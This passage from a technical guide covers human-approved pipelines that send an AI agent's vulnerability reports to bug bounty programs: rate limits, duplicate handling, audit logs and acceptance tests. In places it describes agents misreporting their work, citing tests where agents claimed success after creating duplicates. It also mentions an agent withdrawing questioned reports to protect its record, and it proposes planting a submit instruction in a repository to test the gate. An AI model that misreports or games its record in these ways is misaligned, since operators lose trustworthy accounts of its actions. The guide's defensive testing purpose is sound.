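Recipients set limits too. On HackerOne, a program can require a minimum "signal", which is roughly the average number of reputation points a researcher's reports have earned. For this requirement, HackerOne counts only the past 365 days. Programs can set the minimum anywhere from −1.0 to 7.0 or turn it off, according to HackerOne's *Signal Requirements*.

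The reputation rules show roughly how accurate a researcher has to be. If a share *p* of the reports is confirmed (7 points each) and the rest are closed as not applicable (−5 each), signal is 7*p* − 5(1 − *p*), which gives the last column:

| Minimum signal | HackerOne's description | Share of reports that must be confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| −1.0 | Excludes only researchers with a consistently negative record | 33% |
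| 0.0 | The default for most programs | 42% |
| 1.0 | A good starting point for teams that want lower volume | 50% |
| 3.0 | The top of the range for programs with too many reports | 67% |

Real researchers may need a lower share, because a report closed as informative costs no points.

Researchers below the minimum can usually still send a few trial reports. They get three in total, shared across all the programs whose minimum they miss, HackerOne's *Restricted from Submissions* explains. What happens next depends on the results:

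- If any of the researcher's reports, in any program, is triaged or resolved, all three trial reports come back at once.
- If a trial report duplicates a valid one that was not yet public, one comes back.
- If the program closes a trial report as informative, not applicable or spam before triage, none comes back. The same applies if the researcher withdraws it.
- After the third trial report, the researcher has to wait up to 90 days for three new ones.

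A program can also limit each researcher to one or two open trial reports, and some programs allow none.

An agent that never finds a real flaw can therefore send these programs three reports every 90 days, or about 12 a year. The old rule allowed the same number by freeing up one report every 30 days. The new rule helps researchers who find real flaws, since they no longer have to wait for a timer. These limits don't protect programs without a minimum signal.

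The small firm's agent and human researchers share the same trial reports because they report through one account. If the agent uses all three on false findings, the researchers may also lose access to those programs for three months.

Node.js responded to its month of 30 reports by requiring a signal of 1.0. Node.js says people below that level can still reach the security team through a Slack channel. The channel helps a person with one serious finding, but it would quickly become useless if agents sent the reports they couldn't submit there.

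### Apple's cap and the Bynario case

Apple set a more direct limit in June 2026, capping how many new reports a researcher can have open at once, with a 30-day cool-off period, according to 9to5Mac's *Apple caps security bug reports amid surge in AI-generated findings*. Researchers can ask for a higher limit. Apple's published guidelines do not mention the cap.

The change came to light through Bynario, a seven-person security company. MacRumors' *Apple Limits Bug Bounty Submissions After Flood of AI Slop* (2026) reported that Bynario used an OpenAI model to find more than 50 macOS bugs in three weeks. But the company had sent Apple only 13 reports, eight in 2025 and five in 2026, when it reached the limit and could not report a serious flaw.

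Cluley (2026), in *Apple's bug bounty program is drowning in so much AI slop*, writes that Bynario submitted more than 50 reports in the three weeks, in addition to the earlier 13, but MacRumors and 9to5Mac both say that Apple blocked the company after five reports in 2026. The second account seems more likely, because a cap on open reports is unlikely to have let through 50 in three weeks.

If so, Little's law gives a rough estimate of how restrictive the limit was. Apple had already patched one of the 13 flaws, so Bynario probably had no more than 12 reports open. Apple says it resolves most reports within 90 days. If 90 days were the average, a cap of 12 would allow one report every seven or eight days, and Bynario would need about a year to report 50 bugs. Some of the 50 may not have been worth reporting, but the rest could still have waited for months.

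### Did the cap delay a fix?

TechRadar's *A potentially dangerous macOS security flaw went unreported* says the cap delayed the reporting of CVE-2026-43760, a flaw in macOS Screen Sharing. The flaw let an attacker who knew a Mac's separate screen-sharing password run commands as root, the account with full control of the machine.

The evidence for a long delay is weak. Apple patched the flaw on July 27, and the cap had only existed since June, so the cap can't have delayed the report by two months. Bynario and others had reported the flaw before the patch, according to the timeline in Calif's *No Country for Old Passwords*. TechRadar may also have identified the wrong flaw. MacRumors wrote on August 4, a week after the patch, that Apple was still reviewing Bynario's submissions.

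Even a short delay would have been risky, because several people were studying the same code. Another researcher had found a worse Screen Sharing flaw, which needed no password, and had not told Apple. On August 6 Apple released an emergency fix for a different flaw, reported by Bynario's founder. Fitzl's *Inside the screensharingd bugs* reports that attackers were exploiting that flaw on unpatched Macs by August 12.

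A 9to5Mac opinion piece argues that researchers should have no cap because attackers have none. Cluley worries that frustrated researchers will sell their findings to exploit brokers, who pay upfront and set no limits. Bynario's chief executive estimated that its exploit could fetch $100,000 to $200,000.

These are good arguments for letting serious reports past a cap, but not for abolishing caps. Apple relies mainly on people to check reports, so without a limit a serious report would still wait for a reader, probably behind a lot of junk. Apple's offer to raise the limit is a reasonable exception if Apple answers requests quickly. A sender should ask as soon as its severe findings outnumber the reports it can still send, rather than waiting until it reaches the limit.

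### Sending the most serious reports first

When the number of reports is limited, the order of the queue matters. Suppose the firm can send one report a week and nine are already waiting when its reviewer approves a critical one. If the firm sends reports in the order they were approved, the critical one is delayed by nine weeks, whereas if it sorts them by severity, the critical one goes next.

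The firm should send reports in order of the reviewer's severity ratings. Claude rated nearly all the findings in Garrity's comparison high or critical, so sorting by an agent's own ratings could put almost everything at the front. If the firm sorts strictly by severity, minor reports may never go out while severe ones keep arriving, so it could give every fourth place to the oldest report in the queue, whatever its severity.

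Sorting does not help if every place is taken, which was Bynario's problem. A sender that knows its cap can keep one place free for urgent reports. With a cap of three and a handling time of two weeks, this reduces ordinary reports from 1.5 a week to one. The reduction is modest, and it lets the sender report a critical flaw on the day the reviewer approves it.

The reserved place needs a strict entry test, or the agent will soon describe every finding as urgent. Apple uses such a test for a different restriction. If a researcher repeatedly sends ineligible reports, including AI findings without proper validation, Apple may stop processing their reports for 180 days. It makes an exception for a report that clearly demonstrates the flaw, either by capturing a "Target Flag", a value the researcher obtains by breaking through the protection, or by showing the flaw on a fully packaged virtual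 copy of iOS or macOS. A researcher with a bad record can therefore still report a real emergency, and Apple does not have to trust their description.

The firm could similarly require a successful reproduction and a high or critical rating from its reviewer. If attackers are exploiting a flaw, the report should not wait for a place, but a person still has to approve it. A manufacturer should also exempt its legally required notifications from these limits.

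If the recipient's portal rejects an urgent report, the firm can request a higher limit, try the vendor's published security contact, or ask a coordinator such as CERT/CC for help. The firm should not open a second account.

### Slowing down when rejections rise

A sending rate that works when the agent's reports are accurate may be far too high after a change of model or prompt makes them less accurate. The sending process can detect the drop in accuracy from the recipient's verdicts and slow down automatically.

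One simple rule checks each group of five decided reports. If the recipient rejected three or more, the process halves the refill rate of the token bucket. If the recipient rejected at most one, the process raises the rate by one step, up to the normal maximum. When 80% of the agent's reports are valid, the rule will still halve the rate by chance in about 6% of groups. When only 40% are valid, it will do so in about 68%. A larger group would separate the two cases better but take longer to fill.

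The rule needs to define rejection. Reports closed as not applicable or informative should count. Withdrawn reports should count too, because otherwise an agent with a withdrawal tool could protect its record by withdrawing any report that a triager questioned. A duplicate of a valid report should not count, because the flaw was real, although many duplicates are a reason to search where fewer people are looking. A single spam verdict should stop all sending until a person has reviewed the reports already sent.

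Late verdicts limit how quickly the rule can work. If the firm sends two reports a week and each verdict takes three weeks, the recipient will have six reports before the first verdict comes back. A cap of three open reports would halve that number. The firm's own reviewer can give an earlier warning, since a rise in rejected drafts shows up before anything reaches the recipient.

Slower sending also moves the backlog to the sender. If the reviewer approves five reports a week and two go out, the queue grows by three a week, so the operator has to reduce the agent's searching too. The agent could spend that time testing patches for the flaws it has already found, which would reduce the maintainers' work on each report and let them handle more reports.

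## Sending once, keeping records and testing the gate

Even after a reviewer has approved a report, sending it can fail halfway. Suppose the small firm's sending process submits the invoice report to HackerOne and gets no reply within ten seconds. HackerOne may never have received the request, may still be processing it, or may have created the report and sent a reply that got lost. If the process tries again, the invoice company could receive the same report twice.

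Payment companies solve this problem with idempotency keys. Jena, Dalal and Tishkin (2026), in *The Idempotency-Key HTTP Header Field*, a draft internet standard, describe how they work:

1. The sender creates a random key for the operation and attaches it to the request.
2. The server carries out the request and remembers the key.
3. If the sender retries with the same key, the server recognizes the retry and answers as it would have the first time, without repeating the work.
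4. If the first request is still running, the server returns a conflict error and the sender waits.
5. If the payload has changed, the server rejects the request.

HackerOne doesn't support idempotency keys for creating reports, according to Dreadnode. Attaching one anyway doesn't prevent duplicates, because a server that doesn't support the key can ignore it and create a second report.

### After a timeout

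Dreadnode marks a timed-out HackerOne request as needing reconciliation and blocks retries. A person then has to check the program and confirm that creating another report is safe. The small firm can build the same sequence into its own sending process:

1. Before sending, save a record that an attempt is starting. If the process crashes, the record shows that a report may have gone out.
2. If no reply arrives, mark the outcome "unknown" and block every retry, including automatic ones by networking software.
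3. Fetch the firm's reports from HackerOne and look for this one.
4. If it is there, save its number and link, and mark it as sent.
5. If it isn't there, wait and look again. Then let a person decide whether to resend it.

"Unknown" has to be a separate state from "approved" and "sent". A report in this state should still count toward the sending limit, since the recipient may already have it.

The search is much easier if the report contains a random reference number. The staging system should add the number before approval, so that the reviewer approves the text that includes it. The payments company Stripe similarly advises developers, in *Advanced error handling*, to attach their own identifier to anything they create. In Dreadnode, the link back to the original finding could serve the same purpose.

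HackerOne returns 25 of a researcher's reports per page by default, so the process has to read every page. A company checking its own program could adapt the sample code in HackerOne's *Use cases*, but that code fetches only new and triaged reports. The search should include closed reports too, in case a triager has already rejected the report.

### An empty search is not proof

The report may be missing from the list because HackerOne hasn't finished creating it. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) shows why repeated checking can't fully solve this. The request may never have arrived, or the server may complete it after a long delay. Until the server completes it, the sender sees a timeout followed by an empty list in both cases. Any rule that eventually resends a lost request will also resend a delayed one if the delay is long enough, which creates a duplicate.

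Li tested nine models on simulated services such as email and billing. When a request had succeeded and only the reply was lost, leading models told to act exactly once created a duplicate in 0.5% of runs, because they checked first. When the request was still in progress, they created a duplicate in 56% of runs. Offering idempotency keys on every write cut the overall duplicate rate from 28% to 4%. Automatic retries by the client software reduced the share of tasks completed exactly once from 72% to 50%.

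*RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) counts a retry as justified only if a valid key protects it, or if there is proof that the first attempt ended without effect and can't take effect later. An empty list from HackerOne meets neither condition.

The firm may still have to resend the report, or the invoice company might never hear about the flaw. Waiting a day first is usually sensible because a security report rarely has to arrive within minutes. The second report could begin by saying that it may duplicate one sent the day before, so that a triager can close one copy quickly. The reviewer has to approve that added sentence because it changes the payload. If attackers are already exploiting the flaw, the firm should contact the company another way and ask whether the first report arrived.

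The agent should have no part in the decision. In Liu and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.6 Luna had a valid key and an invalid one. It retried with the valid key in 39 of 40 cases when the prompt called the invalid key an "Alternative key string", but in only 10 of 40 when the prompt called it a "Candidate recovery key". Two other GPT-5.6 models chose correctly every time, but ordinary code can store and reuse a key without this risk.

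### Errors with a clear answer

Most errors are easier to handle than a timeout because they show whether HackerOne created a report:

| HackerOne's response | Is there a report? | What the sender should do |
|---|---|---|
| Success, with a report number | Yes | Save the number and link |
| 400 or 422: invalid contents | No | Correct the payload and get a new approval |
| 401 or 403: login or permission problem | No | Fix the token or its permissions, then resend |
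| 429: too many requests | No | Wait, then resend |
| 500 or 503: server problem | Unknown | Treat it like a timeout |
| No reply | Unknown | Check, wait and let a person decide |

After a 429, the sender can resend the same payload if its approval is still valid. HackerOne sometimes states how long to wait, and Dreadnode records that figure with the failed attempt. After a 400 or 422, waiting doesn't help because HackerOne will reject the same contents again.

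A 500 error is harder to interpret. Stripe tells developers to treat the outcome as undetermined, since the server may have done some of the work before it failed. But HackerOne's API for organizations also used to return a 500 for some rejected requests, such as those missing a required field. A sender can't tell these cases apart from the status code alone, so it should check whether the report was submitted before trying again.

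Dreadnode explains that its change history for a finding shows "Submission failed" both when HackerOne rejects a report and when the request times out. Someone who reads only that line might mistakenly file the report again by hand.

### Catching duplicates at three points

Dreadnode checks for duplicates twice. If an agent stages the same finding again, Dreadnode returns the existing entry. Just before sending, if the finding has already gone out successfully through the same action, it requires the reviewer to confirm that another report is intended. But this second check depends on both the finding and the action, so it can miss a copy saved as a new finding, or the same finding sent to the same program through a different action. A sending process should compare each report with everything the organization has sent to that recipient.

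Catching a flaw that someone else has already reported is much harder. HackerOne lets programs import known vulnerabilities to detect duplicates, but an outside researcher can't see a program's private list. The firm can search published advisories, disclosed reports and public issue trackers, and confirm that the latest version still has the flaw. These checks don't reveal private reports from other researchers.

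The Linux kernel security list now receives duplicate reports daily, according to kernel developer Willy Tarreau, quoted by Willison (2026). He said the list had gone from two or three reports a week about two years earlier to five to ten a day. The Linux kernel documentation's *Security bugs* tells people who find a bug with AI to treat it as public, because several researchers often find the same one on the same day. According to Tom's Hardware, the kernel's new rules also require people to report such bugs publicly.

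Public reporting lets the next researcher see that a bug is already known, but attackers can see it too. The kernel's rules therefore forbid publishing a reproducer or exploit for a bug that may still endanger some users. Posting an agent's usual report, with full steps and a working demonstration, would break that rule, so the sender needs a separate template for public reports.

### Comparing two reports

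To find duplicates automatically, software needs a way to decide whether two reports describe the same flaw. The titles in Anthropic's public list of findings show how easily this goes wrong:

| Method | What counts as a match | Example of an error |
|---|---|---|
| Exact title | The titles are the same | Two findings are both called "Heap-buffer-overflow in libreoffice", but they have different CVE numbers (2026-8357 and 2026-8358) |
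| Edit distance | A few character changes turn one title into the other | "Stack-buffer-overflow in libreoffice" is only four edits away and is a third vulnerability (CVE-2026-8356) |
| Root cause | Both reports describe the same mistake in the same component | A model that isn't sure answers "not a duplicate", and a repeat gets through |

GitHub Agentic Workflows offers the first two methods for issues. The operator can require an exact match or allow an edit distance of up to 100. The higher settings are dangerous. At 100, any two titles of up to 100 characters would count as duplicates, because 100 edits can turn one into the other. GitHub compares each new title with others from the same run and with open and recently closed issues, and records what it dropped and why.

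Both title methods also miss duplicates. "One customer can open another's invoices" and "Missing access check in invoice download" could describe the same flaw, yet the titles have little in common. Comparing crash details can miss duplicates too. *SoK* (2026), a survey of how developers find and fix operating-system kernel bugs, reports that a single defect can produce many different crash signatures.

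Matching reports by root cause is closest to what a maintainer needs, since one fix will usually resolve both reports. But *SoK* calls finding the root cause the hardest problem in triage. *TianoForge* (2026), a triage system for an open-source firmware project, matches reports this way and instructs its language model to answer "not a duplicate" when in doubt. That default is right for a sender, because dropping a report of a new vulnerability is worse than sending a repeat.

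A report can also describe more than one flaw. One of Anthropic's FreeBSD findings has two faulty functions in its title and received two CVE numbers. If somebody else had already reported only one of the flaws, a program that dropped the whole finding as a duplicate would have lost the other.

Software should therefore block a report automatically only if the same payload has already gone to the same recipient. For any weaker match, it should show the reviewer both reports. Some repeats will still get through, as Anthropic's did.

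### What the audit record should contain

If a recipient complains about a report, the sender needs to be able to establish what happened without asking the agent. The record for each attempt should contain:

- the exact payload, including attachments and the hash the reviewer approved
- the recipient, and the account that sent the report
- the name of the reviewer, what they edited and when they approved it
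- the time of the attempt and its result, including "unknown"
- the recipient's report number and a link to the report
- for a resent report, a link to the earlier attempt and the reason for resending it

The log should not contain credentials. HackerOne's API requires the username and token in a header of every request, so a log that saves complete requests also saves the token. Dreadnode's audit view leaves out headers, credentials and full webhook addresses, which can also contain secrets.

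Dreadnode also leaves out the text of the recipient's responses. This makes some errors harder to diagnose, but HackerOne's reply to a successful submission repeats the description of the flaw and includes details of the reporter's account. Saving it would put another copy of sensitive text somewhere people may not think to protect. It is usually enough to save a status code, a cleaned error message and the report number.

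The payload is sensitive too, so few people should have access to it. Dreadnode loads it only when someone opens an entry.

People should correct the record by adding entries, without deleting old ones. Anthropic does something similar in public. It puts a finding's details into a fixed format and publishes only their hash at first. Once it publishes the details, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that it matches. If Anthropic edits the details before then, it adds a new entry with the new hash, and the old entry stays visible as "withdrawn".

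The hash shows that Anthropic had that exact text by the time it published the hash. It does not prove that the finding is correct or that the date beside each entry is accurate. That date comes from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the date Anthropic computed the hash.

### Actions after the report is sent

Approval of a report should not cover what the agent does with it afterward. Triagers ask questions, change ratings and sometimes reject valid findings, and an agent that reads their replies is again reading text from strangers. Every action that changes the report or reaches another person needs its own payload and approval.

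When a company comments on a report in its own program, the approval screen has to show who will be able to read the comment, because that matters as much as the content. A Ruby library for HackerOne's API, described in RubyDoc.info's *Class*, makes comments internal by default, but changing one setting sends the same text to the outside researcher.

Changing a report's severity can move it ahead of others or leave it waiting. The reviewer should see the old rating, the new one and the evidence for the change. An agent should never be able to override a program's maximum severity by itself.

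According to *Disclosure*, an unofficial copy of HackerOne's documentation, a resolved report becomes public automatically within 30 days if the program neither approves nor denies a disclosure request. The reviewer should therefore treat the request as a decision to publish, and check the whole conversation for customer data and passwords. A company can redact a report through HackerOne's API, but internal comments keep their text unless the redaction request expressly includes them.

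If a triager wrongly doubts the invoice flaw and the agent agrees to withdraw the report, the company may never fix the flaw. A person should therefore repeat the test before withdrawing any report. The sending process can check a report's status without approval, because checking doesn't change the report.

### Testing before live use

An operator should test these controls on a sandbox program, where a mistake reaches nobody. HackerOne offers such programs, and Dreadnode publishes acceptance tests for them that use an invented finding. The first eight rows below come from Dreadnode, and the last three fill gaps in its tests.

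| Test | Expected result | Fault it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Test the connection with the right program name, then with part of the name or a program the token can't access | Only the first succeeds | Reports could go to the wrong program |
| Preview the finding | The evidence, impact, severity and link appear, and HackerOne has no new report | The template loses a field, or the preview sends something |
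| Submit it with the severity "info" | One report appears with the right text and severity "none", and the audit record has its number and link | The software converts a field wrongly or fails to record the report |
| Submit the same finding again | Dreadnode asks for confirmation | Nothing catches an earlier successful send |
| Submit several staged findings together | HackerOne has one report for each | The software merges or repeats reports |
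| Use a wrong token | The attempt fails with a 401 | The software hides login errors |
| Remove the token's permission to file reports | The submission fails with a 403 | The token has more access than the operator intended |
| Make a custom field required | The submission fails with a 400 | The software keeps retrying a report that can't succeed |
| Change one character, or swap an attachment, after approval | The process refuses to send and returns the report to review | The approval covers a report number and not its contents |
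| Ask the agent to submit directly | HackerOne has no new report | The agent can reach a token, a logged-in browser or another route |
| Let the request reach the server but discard the reply | The outcome is "unknown" and nothing retries | A timeout creates duplicates |

Passing the connection test doesn't show that the token can file reports. Dreadnode's troubleshooting guide includes a case where the connection test succeeds but the submission fails with a 403.

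Asking the agent to submit a report is a weak test of the gate, because the model may refuse and leave the controls untested. A better test assumes that an attacker completely controls the agent. A tester logs in to the agent's machine with the agent's permissions and tries to file a report using the shell, the browser and every other available tool. The tester should also plant an instruction to submit in a test repository and let the agent read it.

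In each case, the operator should check the sandbox program to see whether a report exists. The agent's description of what happened isn't reliable enough, because in Li's experiments agents claimed success in 90% of the runs where they had created a duplicate.

The small firm can't rely on these results alone because it uses HackerOne's separate API for researchers. It can run most of the tests against a simple local imitation of that API, which also makes it easy to discard a reply on purpose. Whoever runs the tests should repeat them when the API changes. In October 2026, for example, HackerOne's API for organizations began returning a 403 instead of a 401 for some permission problems.

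### What to measure afterward

Once the system is live, the operator should count rejections by reason. Many reports closed as not applicable suggest that the reproduction test is too weak, while many closed as informative suggest that the agent is mistaking ordinary bugs for vulnerabilities. At one report a week, the firm sends about 13 a quarter, and one extra rejection raises its quarterly rejection rate by almost eight percentage points, so it will learn more from reading each rejection than from the trend.

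Categories that mix different events are hard to use. In September, Garrity counted 245 withdrawn findings among the 2,736 in Anthropic's ledger, or about 9%. That isn't an error rate, because the count includes findings that Anthropic only edited.

The sender should count repeats of its own reports separately from duplicates of other people's. Repeats of its own reports should be close to zero, and each one is a fault to investigate. Duplicates of other people's reports are partly bad luck, but if they become more common the longer reports wait for approval, the sender should shorten its queue.

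Review time also has two parts, the time a report waits and the time the reviewer spends on it. A long wait suggests a backlog. If the typical review takes three minutes, the reviewer is probably not reproducing the flaw, since Elastic's engineers need 30 to 60 minutes for a similar job.

For unknown outcomes, the operator should track how many there are, how old the oldest is, and whether each report turned out to exist. Checking them by hand is practical at almost any scale. If one request in a hundred timed out, the firm would have about one case every two years, and Anthropic, at its recent pace of 21 reports a day, would have about 77 a year. A sudden rise would suggest a problem with the connection or the recipient's server, and the operator should stop sending until someone finds the cause.
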